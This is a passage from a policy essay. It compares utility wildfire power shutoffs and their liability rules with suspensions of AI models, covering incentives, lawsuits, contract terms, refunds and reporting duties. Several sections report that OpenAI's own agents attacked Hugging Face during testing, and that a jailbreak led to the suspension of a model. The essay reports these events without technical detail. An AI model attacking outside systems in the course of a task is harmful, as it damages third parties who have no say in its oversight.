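One objection to the first reason is that having to pay for the harm shutoffs do to customers would give utilities a strong reason to count that harm, as the commission wants them to. The court answered that the commission had chosen to have utilities weigh safety rather than their own legal exposure. But by then the commission had found that the utilities hardly weighed the harm to customers in 2019, so its chosen method had not been working.

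The ruling may not bar every suit over a shutoff. The court compared the case with its decision in *Hartwell* (2002), which barred people from suing over drinking water that met official limits but let them sue over water that didn't. By that logic, customers might be able to sue over a shutoff that broke the commission's rules. Someone who received no notice in 2019 seems to have the best claim, because the commission has already found a violation. The court declined to decide whether such a suit could go ahead, and it also left open a narrowly drawn suit over poor maintenance. It did not rule on PG&E's other defence, that a service rule protects the company from liability for any shutoff that is, in its "sole opinion", necessary for safety.

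The commission can't award damages. Customers can complain to it, ask it to stop an improper shutoff, or comment on a utility's fire-prevention plan, but none of this compensates them for a week of lost business. The court accepted that some people might go uncompensated and left that problem to the Legislature. The commission had supported PG&E's position, while Loretta Lynch, one of its former presidents, supported Gantner's.

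The case then returned to the federal appeals court that had asked for the ruling, according to Daily Journal's *Negligence suit against PG&E would interfere with regulator, high court says* (2023). That court must follow the state court's reading of state law.

Other states have had disputes over both leaving power on and shutting it off. In June 2023 a jury in Portland, Oregon, found the utility PacifiCorp grossly negligent for leaving its lines on during a windstorm in September 2020, despite warnings from officials. PacifiCorp appealed. In Colorado, Xcel Energy cut power to about 55,000 customers before a windstorm in April 2024, and the state's regulator looked into the shutoff after complaints about poor communication.

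### Whether utilities shut off power too readily

Critics of shutoffs often make an argument about incentives:

1. A utility can owe billions if its lines start a fire.
2. It owes little for the harm that a shutoff does.
3. It will therefore shut off the power too often.

The cost-loss rule can show how strong this effect is. A company that considers only its own money compares its share of the cost of suspending with its share of the loss from a disaster. If a suspension would remove the whole risk, the company's threshold is:

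**correct threshold × (share of the suspension's cost it pays ÷ share of the disaster's cost it pays)**

In the earlier example, the correct threshold for a shutoff was 3%. A utility that pays a fifth of the shutoff's cost and all of the fire's cost will act at 0.6%. If it pays a fifth of both, it will act at 3%, because only a difference between the two shares distorts the decision.

The first premise is well supported. California courts can make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns even if nobody proves negligence. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of what it expected to owe for wildfires and later agreed to settlements of about $25.5 billion.

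But California has since reduced that exposure. In 2019 it set up a wildfire fund of about $21 billion, paid for by customers and utility shareholders, to cover claims above roughly $1 billion in a year. A utility has to pay the fund back, up to a cap, only if the commission finds that it acted unreasonably. PG&E lost $13.8 million in sales from shutoffs in 2019. If a well-run utility expected to lose that much from shutoffs and to pay only the first $1 billion after a fire, it would shut off the power once the risk of a fire reached about 1.4%. Without the fund, the threshold was 0.08%. The fund therefore removes much of the imbalance, but it does so by reducing what fires cost the utility, which also weakens the utility's reason to repair the grid.

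The fund can run out, and in 2025 the Legislature agreed to raise another $18 billion. The fund also can't protect a utility from a criminal conviction such as PG&E's for the Camp Fire, and managers presumably fear a conviction more than another financial loss.

The second premise is mostly right. PG&E lost less than 2% as much as its customers did, and *Gantner* ruled out one type of claim for damages. The $106 million penalty weakens the premise less than its size suggests, because PG&E could have avoided most of it by sending proper notices while still cutting off as many people. Such a penalty gives a company a reason to handle shutoffs better, but little reason to order fewer of them.

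Public anger is a stronger restraint. It led to the $86 million in credits and brought executives before the commission within days, and utilities face it for the size of a shutoff as well as for how they carry it out. It is also erratic, because people in a large shutoff are angry whether or not the shutoff was justified, and a small rural community that loses power unnecessarily may attract no attention.

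The conclusion also assumes that utilities mainly follow their financial interest, and the evidence for this is mixed. The commission suspected that the utilities had used more shutoffs than necessary in 2019. But PG&E called off its shutoff on the day of the Camp Fire, even though it was fully exposed to claims for any fire, and since 2019 it has spent heavily on making shutoffs smaller. The imbalance is most likely to affect decisions on borderline days, when a manager has to choose between risking a fire that could ruin the company and ordering a blackout that would mostly hurt other people.

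### The opposite pull on AI companies

An AI company loses sales when it suspends a model, but much of the harm from leaving the model on may fall on strangers. Suppose a company would bear half the losses from a suspension but only 5% of the damage from an attack. If a 3% risk of an attack were enough to justify a suspension, the company would wait until the risk was ten times higher, at 30%.

Those shares are invented, and the first may be too large because many subscribers have already paid for the month and customers may move to another model from the same company. Most of the developers in Hua's study who had been using Fable 5 credited Opus 4.8 instead during the suspension, so Anthropic probably kept much of their business. A company has the strongest incentive to keep a service running when the only good substitute belongs to a competitor.

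The strength of this pull is hard to judge from past events. Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5, but it could have done so either to protect its sales or because it believed the jailbreak was harmless. OpenAI has held back one model and paused another to prevent harm, but neither was in public use, so it had less to lose.

The attack on Hugging Face is a clear example of harm to an outsider. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test, but had to detect the intrusion and shut it down itself. KQED reports that it did so days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing. Blame was easy to assign in this case because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. When a criminal misuses a public model, the company can use the idea of added risk as a legal defence, arguing that another model would have given the same help.

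### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to make OpenAI bear more of that cost. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that it knew its models were dangerous and developed them without the necessary safeguards (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested the models poorly and without proper oversight. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

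Bonta also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety and calls it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. A court that finds one can order whoever is responsible to fix it. Such an order could suit AI well because it can prevent future harm as well as address past harm.

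The suit comes close to punishing the second error, though it concerns models under test rather than a public service. If many of the 80 incidents happened before July and OpenAI knew about them, the state can argue that a careful company would have stopped testing until it had fixed the problem. The argument is much weaker if most of the incidents came later or were trivial. No court has ruled on these allegations.

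Bonta expects OpenAI to blame the software, and has already said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He seems right. PG&E couldn't escape responsibility for a fire by blaming the wind, because it knew about wind and chose to run a live line through it. An AI company likewise chooses which tests to run and what controls to use.

If California wins, AI companies will have more reason to suspend a dangerous model or test early. But if a court made them pay for every harm, however careful they had been, they could start suspending services too readily, since users would still bear most of the losses from a suspension. Courts might do better to consider whether the company had reasonable triggers for stopping and followed them.

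### What AI contracts promise

Contracts give little protection to users who lose access to a model. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual subscribers, the company may suspend a service at any time without notice and is not liable for doing so. It promises to try to give reasonable notice before it discontinues a service, except in urgent situations such as legal requirements and security problems. Payments are normally non-refundable. Anthropic also limits its total liability for any claim to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is more. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $120. Anthropic acknowledges in the terms that some countries' laws don't allow such limits.

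Businesses do no better under the standard terms. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that denies liability for any loss from a "Service Suspension", including lost data and profits. A downstream provider that has promised its own customers a working product may therefore have to cover their claims itself. Larger customers often negotiate a service-level agreement, a contract that promises a minimum uptime, but these agreements almost never cover a suspension ordered by a government, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026).

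These clauses are harsh on users, but a company that owed every customer damages for a suspension would have a strong reason to delay it, and AI companies may already be too slow to suspend. The California court had the same worry about damages for power shutoffs, and it applies more strongly to AI because the other incentives already favour keeping the service on. A fairer contract might keep the limit on damages but promise everyone a refund for the lost days, a fallback, and access to their saved work. Those promises would cost the company too little to make it hesitate to suspend.

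### What Anthropic offered in June and July

Anthropic offered some refunds, although its terms probably didn't require them. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Forbes, describes a partial refund for subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* describes the same offer. Singling out people who upgraded after the launch makes sense, since many of them were presumably paying for Fable 5. The deadline was less reasonable, because customers had to decide within eight days of the order without knowing when the model would return. It came back 11 days after the deadline.

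A refund also covers only the subscription price. Tech Jack Solutions points out that refunding a $20 subscription does nothing for a team that had built its work around the model.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers use it for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July, after which they would pay by usage. This was fewer included days than it had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. After a backlash, and hours before the period was due to end, Anthropic extended it to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). It eventually ran until 19 July.

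After that, subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan could claim $100 of credit, worth five months of a $20 subscription. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* presents the credit as help with the change to paying by usage and doesn't mention the suspension. The eligibility rules also don't fit compensation for the suspension, because somebody who joined on 18 July could get the full $100, while somebody who had lost the model in June and cancelled got none of it.

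### Whether the government owes anything

If the order of 12 June was a mistake, people who lost access to the models probably can't recover their losses from the government, because of several obstacles in American law.

Federal law bars most damages claims over officials' policy judgements, even when the officials abuse their discretion. The 2018 Act behind the order also exempts these export decisions from the general law people use to challenge federal agencies, though that doesn't rule out a constitutional claim.

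The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts have read this narrowly where the government restricts trade. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to compensate a gun importer after the government revoked its import permits. Customers' claims would be even weaker. In 1923 the Supreme Court rejected a claim from a company that had lost a valuable contract for steel when the government took over the mill's output in wartime. The court reasoned that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract. Fable 5's users were in a similar position, since the order was addressed to Anthropic and the users lost only what Anthropic would have sold them.

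Making the government pay for all its mistaken suspension orders would force officials to take users' losses seriously. Officials now bear none of those losses, so they have an even stronger bias than utilities toward shutting a service off. But proving a mistake would take years and might depend on secret evidence, and officials who feared costing the government hundreds of millions might hesitate when the danger was real.

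A modest payment that doesn't depend on fault could avoid both problems. In the earlier example, 10,000 people who relied heavily on a model each lost $100 a day. Covering their losses for 18 days would cost $18 million, compared with a total loss of $900 million in the example of a mistaken suspension. If the department that ordered the suspension had to pay this from its own budget, officials would have a reason to keep the suspension short, and the sum is too small to stop them from acting in an emergency. Identifying the right 10,000 people would be difficult.

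### The report after a shutoff

A utility must report to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) within ten business days of restoring power after a shutoff. The CPUC checked the reports on the 2019 shutoffs against a long list of required items, most of which have a workable equivalent for AI.

| What a utility reports | What an AI report could contain | How practical it is |
|---|---|---|
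| The criteria for the decision, and the alternatives it considered | The trigger, who decided, and which milder restrictions they rejected | Easy for a company, though an agency may cite secrecy |
| Why the benefit outweighed the risk to the public | Estimates of the harm prevented and the cost to users | Hard, but a range is possible |
| Copies of every notice, with times, and any failure to give notice | The same | Easy |
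| How many customers it affected | Users, business accounts and known dependent users | Needs figures from downstream providers |
| How switches on the lines limited the shutoff | How many users a narrower restriction kept online | Easy, if the company tried one |
| Wind damage on the lines | Whether the fault works on other models, and whether anyone had used it in an attack | Possible, but some details must stay private |
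| The steps and times of restoration | What had to change before the service returned | Easy |
| Lessons learned | The same | Easy to write, and easy to write badly |

Anthropic's post of 30 June was in effect a voluntary report of this kind, and it came sooner than California's deadline would have required. Anthropic described the cause, its tests on other models, the repair and some of the repair's side effects. It did not say how many people had lost access, estimate their losses, or give the results of any search for real attacks. A company reporting voluntarily will naturally explain the danger in more detail than its own shortcomings, so it is useful to specify what a report must contain.

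The government has explained its decision in much less detail. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that officials acted without published criteria and can cut off a model without ever having to substantiate their reasons. The institute thinks this shows other countries that relying on American AI is risky. Kessler's answers to Congress in July seem to be the closest thing to a public report, and they did not include the technical evidence.

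An agency should have to report on the same points as a company, starting with why it rejected milder measures. It could put secret evidence in a separate part for a judge or a congressional committee and publish the rest. The deadline needs to change too. A windstorm passes in days, so a utility can wait to report until the power is back, but an AI suspension could last for months. If the ten business days ran from the start of the suspension, the government's first report on the June order would have been due at the end of that month, just before it lifted the controls.

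Reports can't replace a regulator that acts on them promptly, and California's regulator took until 2021 to rule on the 2019 shutoffs. Companies may also write very little if they expect their admissions to be used against them in lawsuits. American aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the use of federal investigators' crash reports as evidence in suits for damages, although the underlying facts can still come out in other ways. A similar rule for reports on AI suspensions would let a company admit that it had acted too late, or for no good reason, without its report becoming evidence in such a suit.
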